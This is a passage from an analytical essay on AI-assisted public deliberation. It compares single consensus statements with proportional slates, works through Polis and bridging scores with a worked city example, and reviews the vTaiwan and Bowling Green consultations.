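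Those who used the display trusted the outcome more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and felt they understood the decision better (by 0.77). They were also more willing to comply with it, though this effect was smaller (0.34) and less certain. Losers therefore seem to accept a result more readily when they can see who disagrees with them and why.

That supports a record of reasons, but doesn't quite support the claim that dissenters need to find *themselves* in the output. About half the participants had earlier given a 45-minute interview to an AI system, so they could find their own words in the display. For them, the display raised trust by only about 0.2 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and took the defeat harder. The interview did make people feel more heard, but it had no significant effect on most other outcomes. One participant said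 that feeling heard depended on winning.

The display also misrepresented the group. The researchers chose which profiles to show so that each decision would look like the majority's, and supporters of a proposal saw mostly opponents. Some participants suspected this, but trust still rose on average. People can therefore accept an inaccurate record, which is a good reason to let outsiders check it.

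The study by Fulay and colleagues suggests that three statements would achieve less on their own than with people's reasons attached. It did not compare a consensus statement with a slate, so it cannot show that dissenters would reject C and accept A, B and D.

### The case against showing blocs

Showing the blocs could deepen the divisions between them. Someone who learns that she belongs to bloc Q may start defending Q's text, including parts she doubted. Procedures for slates also search for the statement that best fits each bloc, which may well be the one that most distinguishes it from the others. Groups that used the Habermas Machine, by contrast, were less divided afterward than before.

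There is little direct evidence either way. In Fulay and colleagues' study, exposure to opposing views sometimes highlighted divisions and did not make people more curious about one another or more willing to talk. But their support for the policies and certainty about it hardly changed, so there was no sign that their positions hardened in the short run. Participants saw individuals spread along a line, though, not blocs that each had their own statement. Enríquez and colleagues note that partisans systematically overestimate how extreme their opponents are. If that holds in the city, a faithful statement of Q's view could reassure people in P, while an exaggerated one would confirm their fears.

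Another worry is that printing a fringe view gives it legitimacy. A proportional slate is fairly safe from this, because a bloc needs about n/k people to claim a place. A record has no such threshold, so if the city published every reason anyone gave, a theory that the closure is a plot to confine residents could appear next to R's need for step-free buses. Printing the number of people behind each reason would help, but readers still wouldn't know which reasons are true.

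Making minority positions visible can also harm the people it is meant to help. If only three residents asked for step-free buses and explained why, their neighbours might guess who they were and learn about their health. Fulay and colleagues used pseudonyms and recruited only people who agreed to share their recordings, which many members of a vulnerable group would refuse to do. The anonymity of a consensus statement is an advantage for such a group, because the group can have influence without being seen. An organiser who also wants a record of minority positions could publish the reasons of small groups only with their consent, or describe the need without the personal details.

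People may reject the label that a process gives them. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the people who thought they held a minority opinion overlapped by less than 10 per cent with those whose opinions the software flagged as unusual. Some people who felt isolated had written something quite ordinary, and people who made rare arguments often did not know that their arguments were rare.

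Labels also simplify people with mixed views. All 15 members of R give C a 4, so a council that saw them only as the bus bloc would miss their support for a weekend closure. Fulay and colleagues predicted participants' positions from their interviews, with an average accuracy of 82 per cent, and let each person dispute the placement. A process that sorts people into blocs should offer at least the same chance to dispute, preferably before publication.

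### Rawls, Mouffe, and Dryzek and Niemeyer

These objections reflect an older dispute about what a divided society can agree on. John Rawls hoped for an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different religious and moral outlooks endorse the same basic principles of justice, each for their own reasons. By inference, his idea supports a single text for ground rules, as long as nobody has to accept anyone else's reasons for it.

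Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus is much weaker support for C, because he had in mind the foundations of a political order, not the traffic plan of a city centre. It does not support V either, because an overlapping consensus has content that people could reject, while V has almost none.

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe considers conflict permanent. Jones (2014), in *Chantal Mouffe's Agonistic Project*, summarises her objection that Rawls, in his liberalism, and Habermas, in his deliberative democracy, both refuse to acknowledge conflict and pluralism. Her alternative has rules. Mouffe (2013), in *Agonistics*, gives democratic institutions the task of turning enemies into adversaries, who share a "conflictual consensus". In Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, she adds that adversaries differ from enemies in how they regard each other, not in whether they can agree.

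Mouffe's position seems to favour a slate, since C would present a continuing conflict as settled. This inference has limits, because she wants adversaries to confront one another, and a slate that goes straight from the software to the council would record their conflict without giving them a place to carry it on.

In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) welcome disagreement over values, beliefs and preferences, but argue that it can coexist with agreement at a higher level, which they call *meta-consensus*. Roughly, people may accept that their opponents' values are legitimate, that their opponents' beliefs are credible, or that the dispute is about the right set of options. Tessler and colleagues also use the word "meta-consensus", but for the acceptance of a fair procedure, which is a less demanding idea. In *The Ends of Deliberation*,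 Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) describe meta-consensus as one of the ideal outcomes of deliberation.

Researchers have since developed a way to measure part of this, the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as "people who cannot climb steps must be able to reach the centre", and rank the policy options. For every pair of participants, let *a* be the correlation between their ratings of the considerations and *b* the correlation between their rankings of the options. In the version that Flechtner uses, the index is

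DRI = 1 − 2 × (average of |a − b| over all pairs)

Two people who rank the policy options almost alike (b = 0.9) but share few considerations (a = 0.2) have a gap of 0.7, which lowers the index. Two people who disagree equally about both have a gap of 0. A group can therefore score well while still divided, if its members disagree about the considerations as much as they disagree about the options. In the 12 human assemblies that Flechtner used for comparison, the index rose by about 0.10 on average during deliberation. Flechtner proposes this kind of test for the Habermas Machine.

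Dryzek and Niemeyer were not writing about machine-written statements, so we can again only infer which output they would prefer. Their ideal would require a text that describes what P, Q and R still disagree about in terms all three blocs accept. C alone would not satisfy them, because it leaves out this disagreement. A, B and D would not be enough either, because three separate demands do not show whether the people in P regard R's need for step-free buses as legitimate.

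## Outputs that show agreement and blocs together

Instead of choosing between C alone and a slate of A, B and D, a council can ask for a *combined output*, which reports both the views people share across blocs and the views of each bloc. A combined output is longer than a single text, and the organiser has to decide what goes into the shared part and whose views go into the rest.

### How Polis finds groups and common ground

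Polis, the voting platform described in the first section, has shown agreement and blocs together since before language models could draft statements. According to *Opinion Groups*, a page from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind the software, Polis aims to show participants where they stand among the opinions of others and to bring out common ground. The project reports that organisers usually pass on both the consensus statements and the divisive ones.

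The method described in *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) uses only the votes, not the text of the comments. It starts from a table with a row for each participant and a column for each comment, in which "agree" counts as 1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0. The software fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that comment, and drops anyone who has voted fewer than seven times.

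The software then uses principal component analysis to compress the table into a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike lie close together. It divides the map by k-means clustering, trying two, three, four and five groups, and keeps the number that gives the most compact and best separated groups.

For each group, the software looks for typical comments. It estimates how likely a member is to agree with a comment, divides that by the estimate for everyone outside the group, and also takes into account how far chance could explain the difference. For common ground, it uses a score that multiplies the groups' agreement rates:

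score = product over all groups of (agreements in the group + 1) / (votes in the group + 2)

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes this calculation in words, and Small and colleagues give the same formula under the name "group-aware consensus". The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half before anyone in a group has voted. Because the rates are multiplied, a single group united against a comment can keep the comment's score low. A comment with 75 per cent support in each of three groups scores about 0.42, while one that two groups support unanimously and the third rejects scores close to 0.

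### Polis and the city

Suppose that everyone in the city votes on all five statements, and agrees with a statement if it captures their view at least "well" (a utility of 3). The actual software would need more than five statements, but the arithmetic is the same. The last column shows the highest ratio of any bloc's agreement rate to the rate among everyone else.

| Statement | Bloc P | Bloc Q | Bloc R | Consensus score | Most typical of |
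|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V: make the centre pleasant and accessible | 56/57 | 31/32 | 16/17 | 0.90 | no bloc (about 1) |
| C: close it at weekends | 56/57 | 1/32 | 16/17 | 0.03 | P (2.9) |
| A: close the centre to private cars | 56/57 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 0.002 | P (46) |
| B: keep it open | 1/57 | 31/32 | 1/17 | 0.001 | Q (70) |
| D: first provide step-free buses | 1/57 | 1/32 | 16/17 | 0.0005 | R (82) |

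A one-page summary with the best consensus statement and the most typical statement of each group would contain V, A, B and D. The council would learn more from this summary than from V alone, because it would show that the groups agree on a pleasant centre but make three incompatible demands. It would also show R's demand for buses, which C would hide.

But the summary omits C, which has the highest total utility of the five statements. C ranks a distant second for consensus and is not the most typical statement of any bloc. A compromise that most people like but one bloc rejects can therefore be left out of both parts of the output. Polis's detailed report lets readers sort all the comments by consensus score, so a careful official would still find C in second place.

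Each Polis comment is also supposed to express a single position, so the output consists of single-point statements. The comments most typical of a group show what distinguishes it from the others, which may not be what its members care about most.

### Bridging and vague text

Support from people who otherwise disagree is called *bridging*. V's score of 0.90 shows how a bridging score can reward a vague text.

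The result depends heavily on what participants mean by "agree". If they agreed with any text that captured their view at least "moderately", everybody would accept C too, which would tie with V at 0.90. If they agreed only with texts that captured it "very well", C would still score 0.03 but V would fall to 0.001. V therefore beats C only at the threshold between these two. On a platform that offers only "agree", "disagree" and "pass", each participant chooses their own threshold.

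Real conversations give less cause for concern than V does. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) finds no significant association between how ambiguous comments were and how well they bridged opposing groups in any of four Polis datasets. The correlations were about zero or negative. Bridging may therefore depend more on concrete solutions that both sides can accept than on wording that the two sides can read differently.

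In the Taiwanese conversation about Uber, the 1,238 remaining participants fell into a group for Uber and a group against it, but both supported compulsory liability insurance for drivers, a proposal specific enough for a council to act on. The group against Uber tended to reject a comment that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but did not dispute that taxi services could improve, so less hostile wording brought out agreement that already existed.

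These findings concern comments that participants wrote for their own reasons. A language model that writes hundreds of drafts and keeps the one with the highest bridging score could find texts like V much more often than people do by accident. A correlation over all comments is also weak evidence about the top-ranked comment, which a busy official is most likely to read.

An organiser can guard against this by scoring quality separately from support. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for practising consensus-finding with AI personas, includes a rubric that does this. According to the rubric, an ambiguous statement such as "the wage should be fair" may have high support but low quality, while a proposal with a clear mechanism may have low support but high quality. If the city required the shared statement to address cars, C would replace V.

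### Whose agreement counts

Remesh scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group, whereas Polis multiplies the groups' approval rates. The two scores can favour different statements even when the groups are the same. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one group of 70 people, another of 30, and a statement that 60 of the 100 approve. If 60 per cent of each group approve, the Remesh score is 0.6 and the Polis score is 0.36. If 30 people in each group approve, both scores are 0.43. Remesh therefore scores the statement higher in the first case, and Polis scores it higher in the second.

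The lowest rate also ignores group size and depends only on the group that agrees least. In the city, A and C both score 0 because Q rejects them, although 55 people support A and 70 support C. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) proposes a more flexible score, with one setting for how much extra weight goes to groups with low agreement and another for how much size matters. If groups were weighted by the square root of their size, P would count about twice as much as R, instead of nearly four times as much.

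Both platforms' scores depend on who belongs to which group. The Computational Democracy Project warns that its metric can vary significantly with the groups the clustering finds. If the software grouped P and R together because both like C, A's score would rise from 0.002 to 0.024. The 15 people in R would still reject A, but they would be a minority in a group of 70 and could no longer pull the score down on their own.

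Blair and colleagues applied a Polis-style score to approval votes from the 2007 French presidential election. It ranked the centrist François Bayrou 11th of 12 candidates for bridging, although 47 per cent of the voters approved of him and his supporters were spread across the political range. A candidate with more concentrated support came first. The particular grouping of voters caused this error, since the same score chose a candidate with a broad mix of supporters in the 2002 election.

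Missing votes make the grouping less reliable. In one public collection of Polis datasets, the median dataset contains only 15.5 per cent of the possible votes. Blair and colleagues removed votes from the French data to imitate how Polis selects comments for participants. When few votes remained, the Polis-style ranking correlated negatively with the ranking from the full data. Their version clusters people once at the end, whereas Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, so Polis itself may be somewhat more stable.

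They propose to do without fixed groups. Each comment divides the participants into those who approve it and those who don't, and a statement bridges that division if people on both sides approve it. One of their metrics, *pairwise disagreement*, scores a statement on each division as

4 × (share of all participants who approve both the statement and the comment) × (share who approve the statement but not the comment)

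and averages this over all comments. The result is high when many people approve a statement and those people disagree with one another about much else. It remained much more stable than the Polis-style score when votes were missing.

In the city, V scores 0.64, C scores 0.13 and the other three score 0 because everyone who approves them votes alike. The metric solves the problem of unstable groups but still ranks V first. Blair and colleagues deliberately ignore the content of comments. They suggest that a moderator or a language model could give platitudes less weight, but the reduced weight would apply to the divisions that a comment creates, so it would not lower V's own score.

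Organisers can also combine methods. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a process with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that kept every statement passing at least one of two tests. The first required a minimum level of agreement in every demographic group. The second used the algorithm behind Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, which infers from people's ratings how one-sided a statement is and how much support it has that one-sidedness doesn't explain. A statement that fails the first test because of how the groups were drawn can still pass the second.

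### Ranking for shared support while representing every large group

The simplest way to get several statements from a process designed to produce one is to also return the runners-up. Tessler and colleagues mention that the Habermas Machine could return some of its top candidates. In the city, the Schulze method would rank C and V just after A, so a list of three would still leave out B and D.

Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, propose choosing the k comments with the highest total score among sets that satisfy justified representation. The organiser can use any score, such as a bridging score. Justified representation requires that whenever a group of at least n/k of the n participants all approve of the same comment, at least one of them approves of a comment in the chosen set. To measure how much this requirement lowers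 the score, they divide the best total without it by the best total with it, so a ratio of 1 means no reduction.

They tested this on comments about campus protests from two Remesh sessions with about 300 participants each. For each of ten questions they selected eight comments, so a group of roughly 38 people who agreed on a comment was large enough to claim representation. They used three scores: the number of people who approve a comment; its lowest approval rate among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants; and a rating of its text by Google's Perspective classifiers for qualities such as nuance, curiosity and respect. In the table, people count as unrepresented if they approve none of the eight comments.

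| Score | Unrepresented without the requirement | Unrepresented with it | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Lowest approval rate of the three political groups | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Perspective classifiers | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

With the bridging score in the second row, the requirement reduced the number of people with nothing on the list by almost three-quarters, while lowering the total by less than 6 per cent. That is a worthwhile trade-off for a council. The requirement uses only approvals, so the software doesn't need data on anyone's politics.

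These figures overstate how much the representation requirement lowers the score. Revel and colleagues used a fast approximate method that first picks comments to cover every large group and then fills the remaining places by score. The classifiers' top eight comments already satisfied justified representation on all ten questions, so the entire loss in the last row came from the approximate method rather than the requirement. An organiser should check whether the top-scoring set already complies before changing it.

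In theory the price can be much higher. With the lowest-approval score, it can reach k, so a list of eight could have only an eighth of the shared support otherwise possible. But Revel and colleagues prove that if the participants fall into three groups, each with a comment that all its members approve, the price for eight places is at most 1.6. The price in the experiment was lower because at most two comments were enough to cover all the large groups.

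The approvals in the experiment were mostly Remesh's predictions. The researchers also re-ranked old comments and didn't show anyone the new lists, so we don't know whether readers would notice the difference.

A vague statement can make the requirement ineffective. If approval means at least "well", everyone in the city approves V, so any set containing V satisfies justified representation. The council could receive V, C and A, none of which reflects what Q and R want. Using a stricter standard for representation than for shared support fixes this. Suppose a statement can represent a person only if it captures their view at least "excellently". A list of four must then include A and B, because P and Q both have more than 25 members, and the other two places go to V and C based on their consensus scores.

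That list would serve the council better than the Polis summary, because it contains the compromise as well as the two main positions. It still gives P and Q one statement each, so the organiser should print the number of supporters beside each statement. R would have a claim to D only if the list had seven statements.

### A main text with written dissents

Appellate courts also combine a single result with differing views, by issuing one judgment that decides the case and letting judges who disagree publish their reasons alongside it. In 1896, the United States Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains in *Plessy v. Ferguson*, with only Justice John Marshall Harlan dissenting. In 1954, the Court rejected segregation in public schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*. Harlan's dissent changed nothing for the losing side in 1896, but it kept the argument available to later lawyers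 and judges. It is hard to tell how much the dissent contributed to the 1954 ruling.

Some citizens' assemblies attach minority reports to their recommendations for similar reasons. In the city, the main text would be C, followed by a dissent from Q and another from R. The council would know which text is the recommendation, which it wouldn't with a slate. It would also learn more from the dissents than from B and D, because dissenters have to respond to the main text. B is the statement that the centre should stay open, but in a dissent from C, Q would have to explain what is wrong with closing it only at weekends, and the explanation might reveal that Q's real concern is Saturday trade.

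The Habermas Machine already collects participants' critiques, which provide much of the material needed to show agreement and blocs together. An organiser could ask participants who still object to the revised statement to update their critiques, then print those critiques below the statement with the number of people who support each one.

Courts can let every judge dissent because they have few judges. A process with 1,000 participants needs a threshold for dissents, and choosing it raises the same problem as choosing k. Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI could help participants check one another's factual claims and combine their dissenting notes. A vote count like the Habermas Machine's would then select the notes with broad consensus to send to the whole group. This filter makes sense for factual corrections but not for dissents, because a dissent that needs broad agreement doesn't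 protect the people who disagree. Requiring a fixed number of signatures would work better for dissents.

The effect of published dissents on the losing side is uncertain. Fulay and colleagues measured a gain in trust among losing voters, which suggests that dissents could help, but their participants explored interviews rather than dissents attached to a decision. A majority might also make fewer concessions in the main text if it knows that the minority can write a dissent.

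### Merging statements in stages

A process can also build the shared text from smaller ones. In a scheme that Tessler and colleagues propose but have not yet tested, 1,000 residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The Habermas Machine would find a statement for each table, then search for agreement within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at each level. If the organiser published every level, the output would combine the common text with the smaller groups' statements.

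It would not by itself protect minorities. Suppose the 1,000 residents divide as the city does, with 550 in P, 300 in Q and 150 in R. They sit at random, ten to a table, and each table chooses among the five statements by the Schulze method. P has at least six seats at about half the tables, and A wins there. If a coin toss settles the tables where P has exactly five seats, A wins at about 62 per cent of all tables. If each table then counts as one vote for its own statement, A wins in about 78 per cent of clusters and has a 97 per cent chance of becoming the final text.

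A single election among all 1,000 people would also choose A, so the stages do not create the majority's advantage, but they do hide opposition. About 87 per cent of the time, R would not have a majority at any of the 100 tables, so 150 people's demand for step-free buses could be missing from every statement the participants inspect. In practice the machine usually drafts compromises, and minorities would do better than in this calculation. Small losses would still add up. A minority that kept 90 per cent of its weight at each of three mergers would end with 73 per cent.

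The seating can let a minority win. Six people are a majority at a table of ten, six tables are a majority in a cluster of ten, and six clusters are a majority in the final vote, so 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 well-placed people could decide the result for 1,000. This gives whoever assigns the seats considerable power, so the safest method would be a random draw that outsiders can check.

The organiser could instead seat people with others from their own bloc. The first level would then have 55 tables for A, 30 for B and 15 for D, which amounts to a proportional slate. A majority can still dominate when the blocs merge. If Q and R merge first, B wins because Q outnumbers R by two to one. When the combined bloc then merges with P, A wins.

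Changing the voting rule helps only if the right people take part. Chooi and colleagues point out that an organiser can keep any voting rule and restrict it to statements in the proportional veto core. When only Q and R merge, however, R has a third of the people, so it can block B only if it prefers more than two-thirds of the statements to B. It prefers only three of the five. If all three blocs merge at once, with equal weight for each statement, the core again contains only C and V. The organiser should therefore merge all three blocs in one step and print their separate statements below the resulting text.

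## What decision-makers can use in policy consultation

An official who receives the result of the city's consultation has to turn it into a decision, a budget or a draft law, often without having followed the process. Four tests help judge how usable an output is for this: how long it takes to read, whether the official can tell from it what to do, whether it shows the downsides of each choice, and how easily someone could mislead others by quoting part of it.

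| Test | C alone | A, B and D with the size of each bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | A few seconds | Slightly longer, plus the time to compare them |
| Tells the official what to do | Yes: close the centre at weekends | No: the three demands conflict |
| Shows the cost of each choice | No | Shows roughly who would object, but no money |
| Hard to quote selectively | Hard to cut up, but easy to present as general agreement | No: each side can quote its own statement |

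### Fitting opinions into 100 words

Reading time is the easiest of the four to control, because the organiser can limit the number of words. Most people can read 100 words in about half a minute. A 100-word limit allows five statements of 20 words or two of 50, so the organiser has to choose between including more blocs and giving each a fuller statement. A bloc can state its demand in 20 words but needs about 50 to explain it as well.

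The method of Boehmer and colleagues settles this choice by dividing up the words, so that a statement with more support can be longer. In the city, 100 people share 100 words, so P gets 55, Q gets 30 and R gets 15. R could write: "Run step-free buses to the centre before closing it; some of us cannot climb steps." That uses all 15 words and includes a reason, which D does not. When the organiser counted statements instead of words, R had no claim to a place until the slate had seven statements. A word limit therefore serves small blocs better, as long as they can state their views briefly.

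Very small blocs are still not guaranteed a statement, because a statement needs a few words to mean anything. Boehmer and colleagues mostly required at least ten words for drug reviews and eight for comments on Bowling Green. With a ten-word minimum, a group of nine people in the city would not be entitled to its own statement.

The slates can also be tiresome to read. In one test, a slate representing 80 reviews of a birth control pill was limited to 160 words. One of its 14 statements was just "Disappointing," and two others made the same point in almost the same words.

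Boehmer and colleagues trace this repetition to the order in which their procedure works. It first looks for statements that people would rate very highly. Longer statements need more supporters, and a fairly long one may have too few even if much of a bloc would rate it that highly. A shorter statement aimed at part of the bloc needs fewer supporters, so the procedure adds it and sets those supporters aside. When the procedure later accepts lower ratings, the long statement would have enough support if some of its supporters had not already been set aside. The procedure therefore adds another short one.

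Slates of five statements with no word limit were two to three times as long as those with a limit, but GPT-4o, which stood in for the participants, gave them lower average ratings on all four sets of texts. On one set, the difference could be due to chance. On the Bowling Green comments, the five long statements averaged 2.76 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.54 for the slate with a word limit.

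These ratings measure how well the statements fit the participants, but an official may have other preferences. Fourteen overlapping lines are harder to use than five clear paragraphs, even if each line suits its supporters better. An editor could merge the near-duplicates and add up their supporters, but the organiser would then need to check that those supporters accept the merged text.

### Who settles the trade-off

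C gives the council one course of action because the process has already weighed P's wish for a full closure against Q's wish for none. But the council doesn't see that two people could have changed the result under the highest-total rule. A councillor who knew this might treat C as one reasonable compromise among several.

There are good reasons to leave the trade-off to the council, as a slate does. Councillors have to defend the decision at the next election, and they may know things that the participants did not, such as when the current bus contract ends. Enríquez and colleagues recommend that AI systems offer several options, because a single recommendation can become an anchor, a starting point from which people move too little. Their recommendation concerns citizens who use AI tools, but a councillor who reads C first could easily anchor on it too.

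Tessler and colleagues note that public bodies often fail to act on people's interests because they don't know the range of views. Many issues play little part in elections, and opinions on them don't follow party lines. A council that doesn't know what its residents think needs to learn this before it can use a recommendation, so a proportional set of statements would help it more than a single consensus statement.

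However, a council that receives A, B and D can choose whichever it already favoured and truthfully say that residents asked for it. The people who took part may then wonder why the city consulted them. The council can also easily postpone a decision on three conflicting demands, whereas an official could send C to the traffic department the same afternoon.

How much of the trade-off the participants should settle depends partly on how much they knew. Their compromise deserves some weight if they had costs, traffic figures and time to argue, but the council is probably better placed to choose if they each just wrote a paragraph after work.

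### What each choice costs

Decision-makers can use the ratings to see how many people would be unhappy with each choice. Under A, 45 people would get a policy that captures their view "poorly" or worse, compared with 70 under B, 85 under D and nobody under C. An organiser who has the ratings could print these figures beside either kind of output.

The council would still need people's reasons. Two members of Q may both give C a 2, one because they own a shop that depends on Saturday trade and the other because they just like driving into town.

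Neither output includes cost. The people in R gave D a 6 without knowing the price of new buses, and some in P might support D if they learned it was cheap. City staff could estimate the cost of the leading statements after the first round and let people rate them again. This would delay the result, but the second ratings would be more useful.

In *participatory budgeting*, residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget and see what projects cost from the start. Boehmer and colleagues would like to extend their method to it, with a project's cost replacing a statement's length. They expect this to be difficult. A model would have to invent projects that appeal to voters and fit the budget, which they thought GPT-4o could not do, and someone would have to estimate each project's cost. Current models are more capable, but a council would still want its own engineers to check the estimates.

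### Adopting one point at a time

Anyone who wants the centre closed can quote A alone from the slate, and an opponent can quote B alone, and both quotations would be accurate. Printing "30 of 100 participants" in the same line as B makes selective quotation harder, because a reader will notice if the number is missing. C is harder to quote in part, but a mayor could still announce that residents support closing the centre and leave out the weekends.

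Officials can also go wrong by adopting every point that has a majority, even if they quote nothing out of context. Suppose the city asks three yes-or-no questions, and P's members disagree about buses. Thirty think the centre can close without new buses. The other 25 think a closure would oblige the city to fund step-free buses, and they are willing to pay.

| Group | Close the centre? | If it closes, must the city fund step-free buses? | Fund step-free buses? |
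|---|---|---|---|
| 30 people in P | Yes | No | No |
| 25 people in P | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc Q (30 people) | No | Yes | No |
| Bloc R (15 people) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total "yes" | 55 | 70 | 40 |

Each person's answers are consistent. The people in Q, for example, can refuse to fund the buses because they don't want the closure that would require them. But an official who follows the majority on each question would close the centre, accept that this obliges the city to fund the buses, and then refuse to fund them, which is a combination of views that none of the 100 people holds.

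This is the *discursive dilemma*. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that it can also arise under procedures other than majority voting. Suppose a procedure accepts any consistent set of individual answers, treats all participants equally, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the answers to that question. When the questions are connected as they are here, no such procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers for the group.

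The official therefore has to let some answers determine others. If she starts with the votes on closure and on the obligation, the city closes the centre and funds the buses, although 60 people voted against funding. If she starts with the obligation and the vote on funding, the city doesn't fund the buses and the centre stays open, although 55 people voted to close it. Either order is defensible, so she could pick the one that gives the result she wants.

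Lists of single-point statements are most prone to this problem, because people vote on each point separately. Statements of a whole viewpoint largely avoid it. A, B and D contradict one another, but each sets out a position that somebody could hold. A slate with a word limit could give the two parts of P separate statements of 30 and 25 words, which would show the council that supporters of closure disagree about the buses.

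The smooth wording of a consensus statement can hide a contradiction. "Residents want a car-free centre that everyone can reach, without new spending on buses" sounds sensible, and a majority supports each part. Participants might notice the problem if they read the whole sentence, so the organiser should ask them to vote on the full statement before the council adopts it.

### Ride-hailing in Taiwan

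The best-known policy consultation of this kind took place in Taiwan in 2015, when the government had to decide how to regulate Uber. The consultation used vTaiwan, a process that civic technology volunteers had developed with the government. The 1,238 people in the Polis analysis disagreed about Uber but agreed on compulsory insurance, as the previous section described.

The process produced a list of widely supported statements and a map of the two groups. Officials used the list as the agenda for a public meeting, broadcast live, rather than adopting it as it stood. The transport ministry, Uber and the taxi trade responded to the points on it. People at the meeting could ask whether the points were compatible and who would bear the cost, which the Polis votes could not show.

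In October 2016, more than a year after the consultation, the ministry changed the law by adopting rules for a new kind of taxi, which passengers book through an app and which does not have to be yellow. The drivers and vehicles still needed taxi licences. It is hard to say how much vTaiwan contributed to the change, because the taxi trade was also putting pressure on the government.

The rules did not end the dispute with Uber. Taiwan raised the fines for unlicensed services, and the company suspended its service in February 2017. It returned two months later by working with licensed car-rental firms. The participants' agreement gave the ministry a basis for new rules, but it could not make the company accept them.

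### Bowling Green's 2025 consultation

Warren County, Kentucky, whose main city is Bowling Green, expects to grow from about 150,000 people to 233,000 by 2050. In early 2025 the county asked people what they wanted to see there over the next 25 years. According to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*, anyone who lives, works or spends time in the county could use Polis to post ideas and vote on other people's. The experiments described earlier used comments from an older Polis conversation about Bowling Green.

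*We Asked. You answered* (2025), the results published by Innovation Engine, a Bowling Green strategy firm that helped run the consultation, reports 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes. County News, a publication for American county officials, reports that the consultation drew 3,940 ideas and that fewer than 200 people usually attend the county's public meetings. Turnout was high by that standard, at about one participant for every 19 people in the county.

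The average participant voted on only about 131 of the 3,940 ideas, or about 3 per cent, and the average idea received about 263 votes. The organisers also stored no demographic data, which protected people's privacy but prevents the county from checking how closely the participants resembled its population.

The county received ideas sorted into 12 topics and 70 subtopics, with a short summary of each topic, rather than a consensus statement or a proportional slate. Sensemaker, a tool supplied by Jigsaw, a technology incubator at Google, sorted and summarized the ideas using Google's Gemini model. Readers could also sort the ideas by topic, number of votes and rate of agreement. Enríquez and colleagues prefer AI that finds agreement among positions people have already expressed over AI that writes a consensus for them, and the county mostly used Sensemaker in the way they prefer.

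The topic summaries are quick to read but give an official little to act on. The one on transport, for example, mentions better roads, more walking and cycling paths, and possibly a railway, without choosing among them or giving a cost. The space given to each subtopic also doesn't show how many people care about it. Entertainment venues and activities attracted 330 ideas and early childhood education 25, but one person can post ten ideas, and thousands can vote for a single idea.

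Innovation Engine made selective quotation easier to detect by publishing the full data set. The results page carries a warning to verify its conclusions before using them for decisions. But it puts agreement first and lists subjects residents often raised, including family activities, grocery stores, sidewalks, traffic on Scottsville Road and flooding. Doug Gorman, who heads the county government, said in Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* (2025) that what stood out was how many priorities people shared.

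### From the public's ideas to nine initiatives

The results went to volunteers before they went to the county's governing body, the Fiscal Court. The volunteers, many of them from local companies, schools and public agencies, worked in eight groups on subjects such as housing, tourism and public health. They combined the public's ideas with their own, and each group wrote a report. Innovation Engine then condensed the eight reports with guidance from a steering committee that included Gorman and the mayor of Bowling Green.

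The outcome was Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), which recommends nine priority initiatives. The volunteers presented it to the Fiscal Court on 30 April 2026, more than 13 months after the voting ended. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* says the consultation produced usable insights "in minutes rather than months". That may be true of the summaries, but people took more than a year to turn them into recommendations.

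The plan calls for some of the public's favourites, including development along the river, a children's museum and a regionally owned grocery store. But none of its nine initiatives mentions Scottsville Road or flooding, although residents raised both subjects often. Roads and traffic drew 209 ideas, the third-highest number for any subtopic. There may be a good reason for the omission, such as another agency already dealing with the road, but the plan does not give one.

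Readers also cannot tell whether a proposal such as a larger convention centre came from the public or from the volunteers. The software, then the eight groups and finally Innovation Engine had each condensed the public's ideas. A short note beside each initiative, listing the ideas behind it and the votes they received, would have let residents check what happened to their own ideas.

The plan gives officials more concrete actions than the topic summaries do, such as building a convention centre. It is weaker on trade-offs. It recommends looking for places to build more densely while preserving the character of existing neighbourhoods, and it would protect farmland while the population grows by more than half. Each aim is reasonable, but the plan doesn't set priorities for the difficult cases where they conflict. It also gives no costs for the convention centre, the museum or the proposed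 indoor sports complex.

WNKY's *Warren County eyes future growth* (2026) describes a meeting where local leaders discussed the initiative, but there seem to be no reports of a vote to adopt the plan. Although the Fiscal Court has received the recommendations, it would be premature to count them as county policy.

### The county's land-use plan

The consultation has had a clearer effect on the county's new comprehensive plan, which will guide land use. Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026) calls the strategic plan the basis for the comprehensive plan. The commission's staff and Innovation Engine re-sorted the million votes from 2025 by the comprehensive plan's categories. This produced a "Community Preferences Analysis" with an index of consensus and statements on the main areas of agreement and disagreement, especially about land use.

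The planners thus used the same votes to produce a second output for a more specific purpose. A summary that stresses agreement is a good way to thank residents and attract attention, but planners deciding where houses may go also need to know where people disagree, because a draft is likely to meet opposition there.

The commission's staff, Innovation Engine and the volunteer groups have since been drafting goals and objectives for the plan. The commission scheduled a new round of consultation on these drafts from August to the end of 2026, with face-to-face meetings and online surveys. It expects to finish the plan by the end of 2027.

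| Output | Who received it | What had followed by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
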